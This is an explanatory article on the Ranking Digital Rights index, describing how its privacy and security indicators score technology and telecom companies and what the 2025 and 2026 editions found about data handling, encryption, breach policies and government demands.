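# Ranking Digital Rights: its privacy and security indicators and what they found about user data

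## What is Ranking Digital Rights, and how does it score a company's privacy practices?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a non-profit initiative that grades the world's largest technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat their users' rights. Its main publication, the RDR Index, ranks companies on corporate governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Researchers check a company's public documents, such as its privacy policy, security guides and transparency reports, against a fixed list of questions. They do not audit servers or test software, so a privacy score measures what a company tells the public about its handling of user information. RDR defines user information as any data that is, or could be, linked to an identifiable person.

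### History and funding

Rebecca MacKinnon, an internet freedom activist, founded Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) in 2013 after publishing her book *Consent of the Networked*, about how governments and companies threaten rights online. According to RDR's account in *The RDR Standards Story*, she wanted to find out which companies, if any, led the industry on digital rights, and to give the others concrete steps for catching up. The team developed its first standards with the University of Pennsylvania and published the first index in November 2015, covering eight technology companies and eight telecommunications companies.

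That index had 31 indicators, the numbered standards against which RDR scores a company. The number rose to 35 in 2017 and to 58 in 2020, when RDR added standards on targeted advertising and algorithms. These additions lowered most companies' scores that year, so a drop between 2019 and 2020 does not by itself mean that a company became more secretive. In 2022 RDR split the index into one edition for digital platforms and one for telecommunications companies, because readers had found 26 companies too many to take in at once and a yearly report of that size strained its resources.

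RDR began as a programme of New America, a US think tank. On January 1, 2024, it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that, according to RDR's announcement of the move, assesses 2,000 companies on their contribution to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. RDR has been independent since April 2026. Its fiscal sponsor is Superbloom Design, a non-profit that gives it a legal and financial home because it has none of its own. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, the team also announced a new programme on the makers of generative AI and named MacKinnon as one of its advisers.

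Most of RDR's named funders are foundations. Its *Acknowledgments* (2025) lists the Ford Foundation, Democracy Fund and Omidyar Network as funders of the 2025 edition. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for Ranking Digital Rights* grant was worth $600,000 over two years from May 2021. A funder list that RDR last updated in June 2020 also included the US State Department's human rights bureau. On the same list, RDR promised to take no money from companies it ranked or might rank later. It now tells donors that it accepts no corporate funding at all. In 2026 RDR announced that it had received a major award from a data breach lawsuit, and described the money as a donation that would help it rebuild after becoming independent.

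### The companies and services in the index

Of the 58 indicators, 11 cover governance, 24 cover freedom of expression and information, and 23 cover privacy. Each indicator consists of one or more elements, which are the questions researchers answer. The privacy category covers the collection and handling of user information, demands for that information from governments and private parties, and security.

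RDR published the 2025 Big Tech Edition on April 28, 2025. It assessed 14 companies:

- Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X from the United States
- Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent from China
- Kakao and Samsung from South Korea
- VK and Yandex from Russia

RDR chooses companies for the size of their user base, their geographic reach and their relevance to free expression and privacy. The 2025 edition added ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It left out Yahoo, which had done comparatively well in earlier years, because Yahoo's private-equity ownership did not fit the World Benchmarking Alliance's selection criteria. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025), the edition covered 43 services. They include the assistants Alexa and Siri, messaging apps such as WhatsApp and WeChat, social networks, video and photo sharing services, email and cloud services.

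As of December 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest to cover digital platforms. Ranking Digital Rights (2026) launched its 2026 Telco Giants Edition in June, ranking 12 telecommunications companies. Their average score was 34 out of 100, up from 29 in 2022, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026).

### How the research works

According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*, each edition goes through seven steps:

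1. A primary team collects data on each company and drafts an answer for every element.
2. A second team checks those answers.
3. RDR's staff compare the two sets of results and settle any differences.
4. Staff review each indicator across all companies, to make sure that the same kind of disclosure earns the same credit everywhere. RDR calls this a horizontal review.
5. Companies receive their initial results and can comment on them.
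6. Staff carry out a second horizontal review.
7. RDR calculates the final scores.

In 2020, Ranking Digital Rights did only one horizontal review, after company feedback. It has since added another before feedback. Doing both makes sense because some companies respond more actively than others, and when one company wins a change, a competitor that never asked for it may deserve the same change.

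RDR contacts companies before the research begins and often holds calls or meetings with them about the initial findings. Companies can send written comments and further source documents, but RDR changes a score only if the company points to publicly available documentation that supports the change, so private assurances and internal manuals are not enough.

Each edition also has a cutoff date, which RDR announces to companies well in advance. Researchers save and evaluate the policies active on that date and ignore anything a company publishes later. This rule affected X in the 2025 edition. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and the one it released in September 2024 came after the cutoff, so it didn't count. The 2025 scores were based on policies that were at least about seven months old when the scores appeared and more than two years old by December 2026. The gap was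 longer in the telecommunications edition, which had a cutoff of August 31, 2025, almost ten months before publication.

### From answers to scores

Researchers choose one of five answers for each element.

| Answer | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company's disclosure meets the element in full | 100 |
| Partial | The disclosure covers only some of what the element asks, or is not comprehensive enough | 50 |
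| No | A disclosure exists, but it specifically does not tell users what the element asks | 0 |
| No disclosure found | Researchers found nothing on the company's website that answers the question | 0 |
| Not applicable | The element does not fit the company or service | Left out of the average |

For example, indicator P15, on data breaches, has three elements in Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020). They measure whether the company clearly discloses that it will notify the relevant authorities of a breach without undue delay, how it will notify the people affected, and what steps it will take to address the impact on users. "Clearly" means that users can easily find and understand the statement.

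Here is a hypothetical case. An email provider's privacy policy promises to report any breach to the authorities without undue delay, which earns a yes. It adds that the provider will contact affected users "where appropriate", without explaining how or when, so the second answer is partial. Researchers find nothing about what the provider would do to limit the damage. The score for P15 is then:

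(100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50

Had the third element been not applicable, it would have dropped out of the sum and the provider would have scored 75.

Vodafone has lost ground on this indicator. It was once the only company in the index with a comprehensive breach policy, and it kept its lead for four editions in a row. But in the 2026 scorecard, *Vodafone Group Plc*, Ranking Digital Rights found that the policy was out of date. The company no longer stated explicitly that it would notify authorities without undue delay, and its procedure for notifying affected people lacked detail.

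Ranking Digital Rights then averages the scores of a company's services, giving each equal weight. Suppose the company that owns the hypothetical email provider also runs a messaging app that scores 50 on P15 and a cloud storage service that scores 100. The company's average for the indicator is (50 + 50 + 100) / 3, or about 67. If its other 22 privacy indicators average 40, its privacy score is (22 × 40 + 67) / 23, or about 41. The overall score is likewise an average across all the indicators that apply to the company.

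The total score is an average across indicators, so categories with more indicators have more influence on it. In 2026, Vodafone scored 62 on governance, 24 on freedom of expression and 41 on privacy. Its published total is 39, while the plain mean of the three category scores is about 42. Weighting each category by its number of indicators gives about 38. The remaining one-point difference probably comes from indicators that do not apply to telecommunications companies, such as the one on account security for digital platforms.

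Each indicator counts equally toward a privacy score, however many elements it has. Indicator P18 has one element, which covers whether the company publishes practical advice on protecting oneself from cybersecurity risks. Indicator P11a has ten, all about statistics on government demands for user information. A good page of safety tips therefore adds as much to the score as a complete set of figures on government demands. Services are also weighted equally, so an app with a billion users counts no more than a minor product of the same company. RDR admits that the way it calculates final scores "is not always intuitive". A privacy score is best read alongside the scores for individual indicators.

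A company that has a policy but withholds the relevant detail also gets a zero, the same score as a company that publishes nothing on the subject. Readers can distinguish the two only by checking the element-level answers.

### Three rules behind every score

RDR gives companies credit only for what they disclose publicly. It reasons that published standards guide companies and help investors, advocates and policymakers press them to improve. It also argues that companies should publish their data breach policies before a breach happens, so that people can weigh the risks before they sign up for a service or share their information. Relying on public documents also lets anyone check RDR's results.

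The drawback is that what a company discloses can differ from what it does. A company can score 100 for a well-written policy that nobody follows, and it scores zero for an excellent breach procedure published only on its internal network. Vodafone had led the index on breach policy for years when, in March 2025, the German data protection authority decided to fine its German subsidiary €45 million, partly for weak security in an online customer portal. The high score and the fine are consistent because P15 measures what a company says it will do after a breach, which reveals little about how well it prevents one.

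When a company's policies differ by country, RDR reads the version for the company's home market, where it is headquartered. For Meta, that means the privacy policy for users in the United States. The headquarters' location is the only reason RDR gives for this choice. The rule gives researchers one clear set of documents per company, but it leaves out most users of a global platform. In 2025, for example, Apple stopped offering its Advanced Data Protection tool to users in the United Kingdom after the government there demanded a way into user data. A score based on Apple's American policies would not reflect that loss.

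Scores based on a company's home market are probably too high for some companies. RDR's work with local researchers has pointed to a recurring gap between the policies of telecommunications companies at headquarters and those of their subsidiaries abroad. RDR's executive director, Jan Rydzak, said in *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) that such companies are "consistently less transparent outside their home markets". An American platform's score could instead be too low, since European law may require it to tell European users more than it tells Americans.

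Companies also lose points when the law prevents them from meeting RDR's standards. Some governments forbid companies to reveal the demands they receive, or let them publish only ranges where the index requires exact numbers. Researchers record these restrictions but don't adjust the score for them. According to the *2020 Research Process*, RDR evaluates companies on what they do or fail to do, "regardless of the reason". RDR argues that such laws make companies fall short of best practice, and it wants companies to lobby for better ones.

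Scoring companies this way can be unfair, because strict secrecy laws put some at a disadvantage and strong data protection laws help others. This is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to assign blame, but it matters much less to users, who lack the same information whether the company or the state chose to withhold it. RDR makes small allowances for legal limits in two indicators. P11a gives credit for listing the types of demands that the law bars a company from disclosing, and P12, which covers notifying users, gives credit for explaining when the company might be unable to notify them.

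## What do the privacy and security indicators ask?

The privacy category has 18 numbered indicators. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) split five of them in two, making 23 in total, with 130 elements. P1 and P2 cover a company's policy documents, P3 to P9 its handling of user information, P10 to P12 outside demands for that information, and P13 to P18 security. RDR's *2020 Indicators* gives the full wording, with guidance for researchers and a glossary. The 2025 edition used the same indicators and methodology as the 2022 one, according to RDR's *Score changes since 2022*, although RDR re-assessed a few elements.

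RDR assesses few services on all 130 elements. Eighteen apply only to companies that run an app store or a store for "skills", the add-on functions of a voice assistant such as Alexa. In these elements, RDR holds the store's owner partly responsible for what other developers do. For instance, it asks whether the owner checks that each app's privacy policy tells users what information the app collects and how long the app keeps it.

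### Disclosure and commitment elements

The elements fall into two kinds, although RDR has no names for them. On disclosure elements, a company gets credit for any clear answer, whatever its practice. For example, one element in P6 covers how long a company keeps each type of user information, and as worded, "seven days" and "forever" would earn the same credit. On commitment elements, a company gets credit only for an answer that protects users. Element 6 of P7, for example, requires a company to clearly disclose that targeted advertising is off by default. A company that discloses that it targets ads by default gets no credit, and neither does one that discloses nothing.

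RDR considered a softer version of that element. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2019), a set of draft indicators, had one element on whether targeted advertising was on or off by default and another on whether users could opt in. A company could have earned credit for disclosing that targeted advertising was on by default. The final text has a single element, which a company satisfies only if targeted advertising is off by default. RDR had already written in the draft that such features "benefit the company at the expense of user privacy" and should be off unless there is a narrow, clearly stated exception.

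| Subject | Disclosure element | Commitment element |
|---|---|---|
| Collection (P3a) | What types of user information the company collects | It collects only what the service needs |
| Inference (P3b) | How it infers each type | It infers only what the service needs |
| Sharing (P4) | The names of all third parties that receive user information | None on the company's own sharing |
| Retention (P6) | How long it keeps each type | It deletes all user information after a user closes an account |
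| Targeted advertising (P7) | None | It is off by default |
| Encryption (P16) | None | End-to-end encryption is on by default |

Disclosure elements reward openness, which is useful because regulators or journalists can hold a company to its own words. But an invasive company can score as well as a restrained one. This is clearest in P4, where a company could sell everything it knows about its users to hundreds of advertisers and still get full marks for its own sharing if it said what it shared and named every buyer.

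Companies earn credit on commitment elements by promising to treat users better. These elements are more common in the security indicators than in those on data handling. A high score on collection or sharing therefore mostly means that a company is open about its practices, while a high score on encryption means that it says it provides specific protections.

### What counts as user information

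RDR defines user information broadly. It includes private messages, posts, account settings, access logs, purchased data, anything the company has inferred, and all metadata, meaning data about a communication such as its time and recipient. A record without a name also counts if someone could trace it to a person by combining datasets or mining them for patterns.

Almost no information a company holds about individuals is anonymous under this definition. Ranking Digital Rights makes an exception for information used only to produce overall figures, such as a service's number of monthly users. According to its glossary, skilled analysts can often identify the people in supposedly anonymous records, especially if they can match the records against another dataset.

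De-identified information, a weaker category, is user information from which a company has removed or obscured names, email addresses and government ID numbers, as well as technical identifiers such as IP addresses, cookies and device numbers. RDR acknowledges the debate about how well this works but still treats it as a positive step.

P1a covers whether a company's privacy policy is easy to find, available in the main languages of its home market and presented understandably, for example with summaries or clear section headings. P2a covers whether the company commits to notifying users directly before any change to the policy takes effect, says how and how far in advance it will do so, and keeps a public archive or log of changes. P1b and P2b apply similar standards to policies on developing algorithms.

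### Collection and inference

Under P3a, a company should state what types of user information it collects and how it collects each one. It should also commit to data minimization, which means collecting only what it needs for a clearly stated purpose. The information must be "directly relevant and necessary" to the service. A torch app that collects its users' contact lists, for example, would probably not meet this standard.

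Even a complete list of the data a company collects can leave users unaware of what the company infers from it. Suppose a map app's policy says plainly that it records users' locations, and a user accepts this because a map needs a location. The company then notices weekly visits to a cancer clinic and concludes that the user is ill. The user never entered that information and has no reason to expect the company to have it.

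P3b, which RDR added in 2020, covers this gap. Its three elements match those on collection: what the company infers, how it infers each type of information, and whether it limits inference to what the service needs. RDR defines data inference as predicting users' behaviour, preferences and private lives from information a company has collected. These predictions may concern race, gender, sexual orientation or political views. Every indicator has equal weight in the privacy score, so disclosure about inference counts as much as disclosure about collection.

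Such predictions can be intimate. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) wrote in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blogs, that Facebook may be able to infer a user's sexual orientation, race, political opinions and imminent suicide attempt. They added that outsiders had used Facebook data to decide who was eligible for a loan.

RDR's guidance for P3b cites an argument that Wachter and Mittelstadt make in their law review article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. The argument starts from the fact that companies' predictions about people are often unintuitive. People have a rough sense of what others will conclude from their behaviour, and they adjust how they act. With large datasets they lose that sense, because an algorithm may find a link that no person would guess. They can't predict what a company will conclude about them, understand how it reached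 that conclusion or refute it if it is wrong. Yet the conclusion may affect which ads they see or whether they get a job.

When the article appeared, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people rights to see, correct, delete and move their personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt found these rights much weaker for inferences, which they called "economy class" personal data. The European Court of Justice had mostly confined data protection law to the information that goes into a decision. People therefore had some control over how companies collected their data but "very little control over how it is evaluated".

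Their proposed remedy goes further than P3b. For high-risk inferences, a company would have to show in advance that the source data is acceptable to use, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. P3b covers what a company infers and how, and P7 and P8 cover deleting and viewing the results. No element in the privacy category covers how accurate inferences are or whether users can correct a false one, so a company could get full marks on P3b even if its inferences were no better than guesses.

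RDR's guidance says that companies should not try to infer religion, sexual orientation or health status unless the service directly requires that information. RDR's draft added that even then, the company should ask the user instead of inferring the answer, but RDR dropped this from the final guidance.

### Sharing, purpose and retention

P4 asks whether the company shares each type of user information, what types of third parties receive it, and whether they may include governments or legal authorities. RDR counts selling the information, giving it away or letting a third party access it as sharing. P4 also asks for the names of all third parties. A policy that mentions only "advertising partners" identifies a type of recipient but doesn't tell users which firms now hold their data.

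P5 covers the reasons for collecting, inferring and sharing each type of information. One element covers whether the company combines information from its different services, and why. This matters most for companies with many products, since a person's emails, searches and viewing history reveal more together than separately. P5 also includes a commitment to use information only for the purpose for which the company collected or inferred it (use limitation). For example, if a user provides a phone number to secure an account, the company shouldn't use it to target ads.

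P6 covers retention, which is how long the company keeps information. A service that records activity continuously and deletes the records once a week has a retention period of one week. If a policy gives no period, researchers must assume that the company never deletes the data. P6 also covers what de-identified information the company keeps and how it removes the identifiers.

In the remaining elements on a company's own data retention, RDR asks whether the company deletes all user information after someone closes their account, and how soon. Deleting everything is a demanding standard, because a company may want to keep some records, and laws sometimes require it to. RDR expects companies to tell users about such laws.

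### Control, access and tracking on other sites

P7 covers the choices users have while their accounts are open. For each type of information, RDR asks whether users can control its collection and whether they can delete it. It also asks whether users can stop the company from trying to infer information about them, and whether they can delete what it infers. Deletion here means removing a specific type of information without closing the account. Going by their wording alone, these elements measure what a company discloses, so a clear statement that users have no choice would also count as an answer.

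P7 requires companies to give users actual options to control targeted advertising. RDR accepts either an opt-in, where the company waits for permission to use the data, or an opt-out, where it uses the data until the user tells it to stop. The Ranking Digital Rights glossary calls this definition "potentially controversial" because many privacy advocates accept only opt-in. A company with a working opt-out can therefore earn credit for offering control, but it fails element 6 if targeted advertising is on by default.

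Another element, for phones and voice assistants, covers whether users can control the device's location functions. RDR reasons that an app's privacy settings are of limited use if the device itself keeps collecting location data. Two other elements of P7 cover the use of data to develop algorithms.

P8 covers whether users can get a copy of the information a company holds about them, what the copy includes, and whether it comes in a structured format that other software can read easily. The copy should contain both private and public-facing information, and everything the company has inferred about the user. RDR also wants users to be able to see their advertising audience categories, the groups a company assigns them to based on shared traits or interests so that advertisers can choose whom to reach.

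The 2019 draft had a separate indicator on advertising, P19, with five elements. Users would have been able to find out which categories each ad was aimed at and which advertisers had tried to reach them, both on the platform and elsewhere on the internet. RDR kept only the list of categories a company has assigned to the user, and moved it to P8. If a company had a perfect P8 score, a user could therefore find out that the company had labelled them "interested in weight loss", but not which advertisers had paid to use that label.

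P9 covers information from outside the company's own services. A company may collect it through technical means, such as a "like" button on a news site that reports visits to a social network. It may also buy data or receive it under a contract, a route RDR added in the 2020 revision because such data can feed the company's inferences. For both routes, P9 asks what the company collects, how and why it does so, and how long it keeps the data. This can matter even to people who have never opened an account, since a button on another site may record their visits too.

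RDR also uses P9 to check whether companies respect "user-generated signals", which are universal requests not to be tracked. The main example in RDR's glossary is Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends such a request to every site the user visits. Companies are free to ignore it, and many do. An opt-out that works for only one company doesn't count, and neither does a browser add-on that the company makes users install. Company-specific opt-outs often rely on a cookie, so users who clear their cookies to protect their privacy accidentally switch tracking back on.

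### Demands for user information

P10 to P12 cover requests for user information from governments and private parties. P10a covers how a company handles court orders, other demands from officials and demands from foreign governments, including whether it examines each demand before responding and commits to resisting those that are inappropriate or too broad. P11a calls for statistics, including the number of demands from each country, the number of accounts affected, and whether the authorities wanted stored data or live access to communications. P12 concerns whether the company tells users that someone has demanded their information.

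A private request comes from a non-governmental party outside any formal legal process. For example, one company might email another to ask for a user's IP address. P10b covers the process for handling these requests, and P11b covers the number of requests. Until 2020, P10 and P11 each combined private requests with government demands. Ranking Digital Rights (2020) explained that in the equivalent indicator on content removal, companies were more open about governments than about private parties, and a combined score hid this difference. It split that indicator, then split P10 and P11 in the same way.

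### Security

P13 covers a company's internal security. RDR asks whether the company limits and monitors employees' access to user information, whether its security team audits its products, and whether it also commissions outside audits. A company can get full credit without publishing audit results, as long as it clearly discloses that it conducts or commissions the audits.

P14 deals with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Outside researchers often discover these, so a company should give them a way to report what they find and say how quickly it will review a report. It can earn credit for that time frame without saying when it will fix the flaw. It should also promise not to sue researchers who follow its reporting rules, because otherwise someone who finds a serious flaw may decide it is safer to stay silent.

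Most of P14's 11 elements apply only to particular products, mainly phones and voice assistants. For example, RDR asks whether updates arrive over an encrypted channel, which makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with them on the way. It also asks until what date the company will provide security updates, and whether the company commits to providing them for at least five years after release. A phone maker that publicly promises two years of updates therefore earns credit for the date but not for the five-year commitment.

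RDR asks additional questions of companies that adapt someone else's operating system, as Samsung does with Google's Android. When Google fixes a flaw, such a company may have to adjust the fix before sending it to users, who remain exposed in the meantime. RDR asks these companies what they changed and how the changes affect updates. It also expects them to commit to providing security patches within a month of a vulnerability becoming public.

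P15, on data breaches, does not specify what kind of remedy a company should offer the people affected. None of its three elements covers how many breaches the company has had.

P16 applies to digital platforms and has four elements on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it:

- The company encrypts communications in transit by default. This stops outsiders, such as the user's internet provider, from reading messages on the way, but the company may still be able to read them on its servers.
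- It uses unique keys. With this method, called forward secrecy, each session or message gets a new key, so a thief who steals one key can't unlock past or future conversations.
- Users can turn on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message and shuts out the company itself. For data on a device, the equivalent is full-disk encryption, which only the device's user can unlock.
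- End-to-end or full-disk encryption is on by default.

A messaging service that only encrypts messages in transit and uses unique keys would score 50 on P16, even if its staff could read every message. Offering end-to-end encryption as an option would raise the score to 75. Turning it on by default would earn the last 25 points and protect people who never open the settings menu.

P17, which also applies to digital platforms, concerns break-ins to individual accounts. It asks whether the company uses advanced authentication, such as a code in addition to a password, whether users can review their recent account activity, and whether the company warns them about anything unusual. P18 covers educational material, such as tutorials on privacy settings or advice on recognizing phishing, where a scammer poses as a trusted sender to steal login details. The 2019 draft of P18 also asked companies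 to teach users how to protect themselves from the privacy risks of the companies' own targeted advertising, but RDR's final version covers only threats from malicious actors.

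## What did the index find about data handling and security?

In the 2025 Big Tech Edition, companies disclosed much more about how they protect user information than about what they do with it, averaging 61 out of 100 on security and 36 on data handling. Both figures come from Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025), which groups related indicators into "lenses". The data handling lens averages the eight indicators from P3a to P9, and the security lens averages P13 to P18.

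Companies averaged 41 on the government demands lens and 10 on the private requests lens. These two lenses measure privacy less precisely because they also cover demands to remove content or restrict accounts.

Many companies did well on one lens and badly on another, as the scores of these seven show:

| Company | Data handling | Security | Government demands | Private requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
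| X | 45 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Samsung | 43 | 47 | 8 | 0 |
| Apple | 41 | 75 | 72 | 13 |
| Meta | 36 | 59 | 68 | 13 |
| Kakao | 33 | 64 | 55 | 29 |
| VK | 31 | 51 | 10 | 2 |
| Amazon | 25 | 55 | 21 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 companies | 36 | 61 | 41 | 10 |

Microsoft had the highest security score, 76, and Alphabet the highest on government demands, 82, according to Ranking Digital Rights.

Apple scored highest in the privacy category as a whole, with 55, little more than half the available points. Microsoft came second. Alphabet was third with 49, according to its scorecard in Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms* (2025). ByteDance, which RDR assessed mainly on TikTok, scored 46, and Samsung scored 37. Amazon and VK had the lowest scores.

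### Which stages of data handling are most opaque?

Users' control over their own information is one of the weakest areas. Apple scores highest on Ranking Digital Rights' *P7. Users' control over their own user information* with 41, followed by Alibaba with 35, while Meta scores lowest with 9. The 14 companies average 24. The data handling lens averages 36, so its other seven indicators must average about 38.

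This is probably partly because full marks on P7 require targeted advertising to be off by default, in addition to openness. Alphabet, which makes most of its money from targeted advertising, scored 20. Apple leads partly because of App Tracking Transparency, which lets iPhone users stop other companies' apps from tracking them. The feature has led to antitrust litigation in France and Germany over its effect on outside developers.

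Even companies that otherwise do well have gaps in their policies on inferring user information. Apple led the privacy category but, according to Ranking Digital Rights, "remained silent on how it infers user information". Google did not clearly explain what it infers, and TikTok did not commit to limiting inference to what its service needs. Among the companies that improved, Baidu gave more detail about its inferences, and Samsung began to explain why it makes them.

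Google was unclear about how long it keeps the information it collects. TikTok said little about retention and, according to Ranking Digital Rights, did not make clear whether it deletes all of a user's data after they close their account. Samsung, however, now states how soon it deletes data after an account closes.

Companies seem more willing to describe what data they collect, although some descriptions are vague. TikTok, for example, listed the types of data it collects, but not always in specific terms. Baidu named several third parties that receive user data, while Google remained unclear about what it shares.

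Telecommunications companies also disclose little about data retention. In the 2026 edition, six of the 12 operators scored zero on this indicator, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *P6. Retention of user information*. Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica scored highest, at 70, and the average was 20. The five highest scorers are all based in Europe, where data protection law requires companies to tell people how long they will store their data or how they decide. The law probably explains much of the difference in scores.

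### Why did Samsung and X do so well on data handling?

Samsung came second on data handling but near the bottom of the privacy category. Its Ranking Digital Rights scorecard ranks it ninth on privacy, but according to the executive summary, only Amazon and VK did worse. Both can be true only if Samsung tied with three other companies.

A comparison with Apple shows where Samsung lost ground. Apple's privacy score was 18 points higher, although it scored two points lower on data handling. All 23 privacy indicators count equally, so the lens scores give a rough breakdown of the gap:

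- **Data handling, eight indicators:** 8 × (41 − 43) / 23, or about −0.7 points
- **Security, six indicators:** 6 × (75 − 47) / 23, or about 7.3 points
- **The other nine indicators:** the remaining 11.4 points

Four of those nine indicators cover policy documents, and the other five concern demands for user information. Apple was the most transparent company on those five, while Samsung disclosed almost nothing. Samsung published no figures on government demands for user data and did not explain how it handles them. Kakao, also South Korean, does explain this, so national law is unlikely to be the reason Samsung does not.

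RDR assessed only one Samsung service, its version of Android, so the data handling score does not cover the company's televisions. In late 2024, researchers found tracking technology in Samsung's smart TVs that recognizes what is playing, and RDR described the ways to opt out as "nebulous". Some of Samsung's credit also comes from its app store's strong privacy requirements for other developers' apps. Those rules protect users, but they don't restrict what Samsung itself does with their data.

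X led on data handling in the 2025 edition, even though its overall score had the largest decline in the index's history. Its published total fell from 56 in 2022 to 40 in 2025. Ranking Digital Rights put the like-for-like drop at 14.62 points, after re-scoring a few of the 2022 answers under its refined criteria.

Most of that decline had little to do with data handling. After Elon Musk took the company private, X stopped disclosing who oversees human rights issues, and it lost more points for missing transparency reports, but the data handling lens doesn't cover either subject.

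X's leading score of 45 is also modest, at less than half the available credit. X scored 25 on user control, about the same as the average company, so it must have averaged about 48 on the other seven indicators. Most of the questions in those seven are disclosure elements, so X's first place shows that its privacy policy explained more than its competitors' did, but it is weak evidence that X handles user data with more restraint.

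### Breach policies, updates and audits

Samsung's biggest advance was on data breaches. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) found that the company disclosed nothing about how it would respond to one. By 2025 Samsung had promised to notify users and the authorities without delay, and its published process was among the strongest in the index. Google and TikTok still disclosed no breach policy.

Samsung also committed to seven years of security updates for its devices, up from four in 2022. No company in the index had previously offered more than five. Samsung disclosed more about its security audits too. These changes helped raise its privacy score by nine points, by far the largest gain of any company. Even so, its security score was the lowest of all 14 companies.

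Other companies became less open. Apple withdrew earlier statements about its security audits, leaving it unclear whether the company still monitors employees' access to user information. VK stopped publishing important details about its encryption and about how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Google became more open by disclosing that it has a team that audits its products, but it did not say whether it also commissions outside audits.

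Apple may monitor its staff exactly as it did before deleting the statement, but its score reflects the loss of a public commitment that users could hold it to.

### What has happened to encryption at Meta and Apple?

In its executive summary, Ranking Digital Rights wrote that Meta had turned on end-to-end encryption by default for Messenger and Instagram chats, which it counted among the good news of 2025.

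The claim holds for Messenger but appears to be wrong for Instagram. *Facebook removes clarification of default encryption of messages* (Naidu, 2025) dates Messenger's default encryption to December 2023. Instagram users had to turn encryption on themselves, and could do so only in certain regions, as Fight for the Future (2026) and other human rights groups pointed out in a letter to Meta's executives.

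Meta later announced that it would discontinue optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages as of May 8, 2026. The steering committee of the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose members include Mozilla and the Internet Society, asked the company to reverse the decision. Without the feature, Instagram could earn no credit on two of the four elements of P16, the encryption indicator. Meta's published score predates the change.

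In September 2025, Facebook also cut a passage about Messenger from its guidelines for law enforcement. The passage explained that Facebook cannot hand over the unencrypted content of protected chats. Naidu, who works on a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, thought the cut created uncertainty about what Facebook will disclose. The edit alone does not mean that the encryption is weaker, and in April 2026 the coalition still described Meta as making end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger.

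Apple's retreat concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. According to Apple's *Advanced Data Protection Analytics & Privacy*, the setting lets only a user's trusted devices decrypt most of their iCloud data. Users must first set up a recovery key or contact, because Apple can't unlock the data if they lose access.

RDR called Apple's withdrawal of the tool from the UK "unprecedented" and warned that it could lead the company to accept similar government demands elsewhere. The withdrawal came too late to affect Apple's score, and the company's encryption policies were one of the main reasons it ranked first on privacy.

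### How do the results compare with earlier years?

The large American platforms' overall scores have barely changed since 2020, when new standards lowered most companies' scores. Microsoft scored 50 in 2020, 2022 and 2025. In the same years, Alphabet scored 48, 47 and 49, and Apple scored 43, 44 and 44. These totals include governance and freedom of expression, but Apple's privacy score also stayed the same between 2022 and 2025.

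The weakness on data handling predates the current indicators. In 2019, Microsoft was the most transparent platform company on privacy, yet Ranking Digital Rights (2019) noted that it disclosed less than some of its peers about how it handles user data. The index has no comparable 2019 results on data inference, because the indicator for it, P3b, dates only from 2020.

In 2020, companies disclosed especially little about the data they obtain from outside their own services. Platforms averaged about 20 on Ranking Digital Rights' *P9. Collection of user information from third parties*, and Samsung, Kakao and Yandex scored zero. Samsung has since added information about cookies and the data it collects from third parties. Apple, which scored 20, still had not explained by 2025 what user information it acquires through purchases or contracts.

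Two Chinese companies have given users better access to their data. Baidu began letting people obtain a copy of their personal information, and Alibaba added new ways to do so. Both changes have a practical benefit for users, which is not true of every increase in a transparency score.

Progress on government demands was slower. Almost all companies gave some account of how they respond to orders for user data, but half published no report on how many they receive. In a press release, World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) described Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as silent on such demands. This was slightly too harsh on Tencent. Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency from Chinese tech* (2025) reported that the company pledged to "carefully review" government demands and to notify users when the law allows, though it still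 scored only 12 on the government demands lens.

### How did companies respond?

After the 2025 edition came out, the digital rights organization Access Now sent each of the 14 companies a recommendation. Only Alibaba's dealt mainly with data handling. Access Now asked the company to disclose every type of user data it infers and shares, to say how long it keeps each type it collects, and to give users enough options to control how it uses their data. Amazon's recommendation covered government requests for data and content, and TikTok's covered the use of personal data to develop algorithms. Most of the others concerned human rights assessments, algorithms or content moderation.

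By October 20, 2025, only Meta and Microsoft had replied. Meta described how users can already seek a remedy and argued that its encrypted services raise different challenges from its public platforms. Microsoft described its impact assessments in detail. It also said it had commissioned an outside review of the human rights most at risk from its business, and promised to publish a summary.

Companies had been more responsive in 2022. Six of the 14 replied to a similar campaign, and Samsung sent two sentences saying it was in contact with RDR, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Samsung's response to Ranking Digital Rights Scorecard 2022 & key recommendation*. Meta was the only company to question RDR's standards and findings, and RDR published a rebuttal, *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (Rydzak and Ucciferri, 2022).

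A company that doesn't respond to Access Now may still take the index into account. Samsung sent Access Now almost nothing of substance in 2022 and then made the largest privacy improvement of any company, although it may have changed its policies for other reasons, such as a new law.

### Do companies do what they disclose?

Evidence from regulators and security researchers suggests that a good score does not reliably indicate what happens to data in practice. Kakao scored 64 on security, slightly above average. In May 2024, South Korea's privacy regulator fined it 15.1 billion won (about $11 million) for a leak of about 65,000 users' personal data, which the regulator blamed on Kakao's lax protection measures. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, reported that the fine was the highest such penalty ever for a domestic company.

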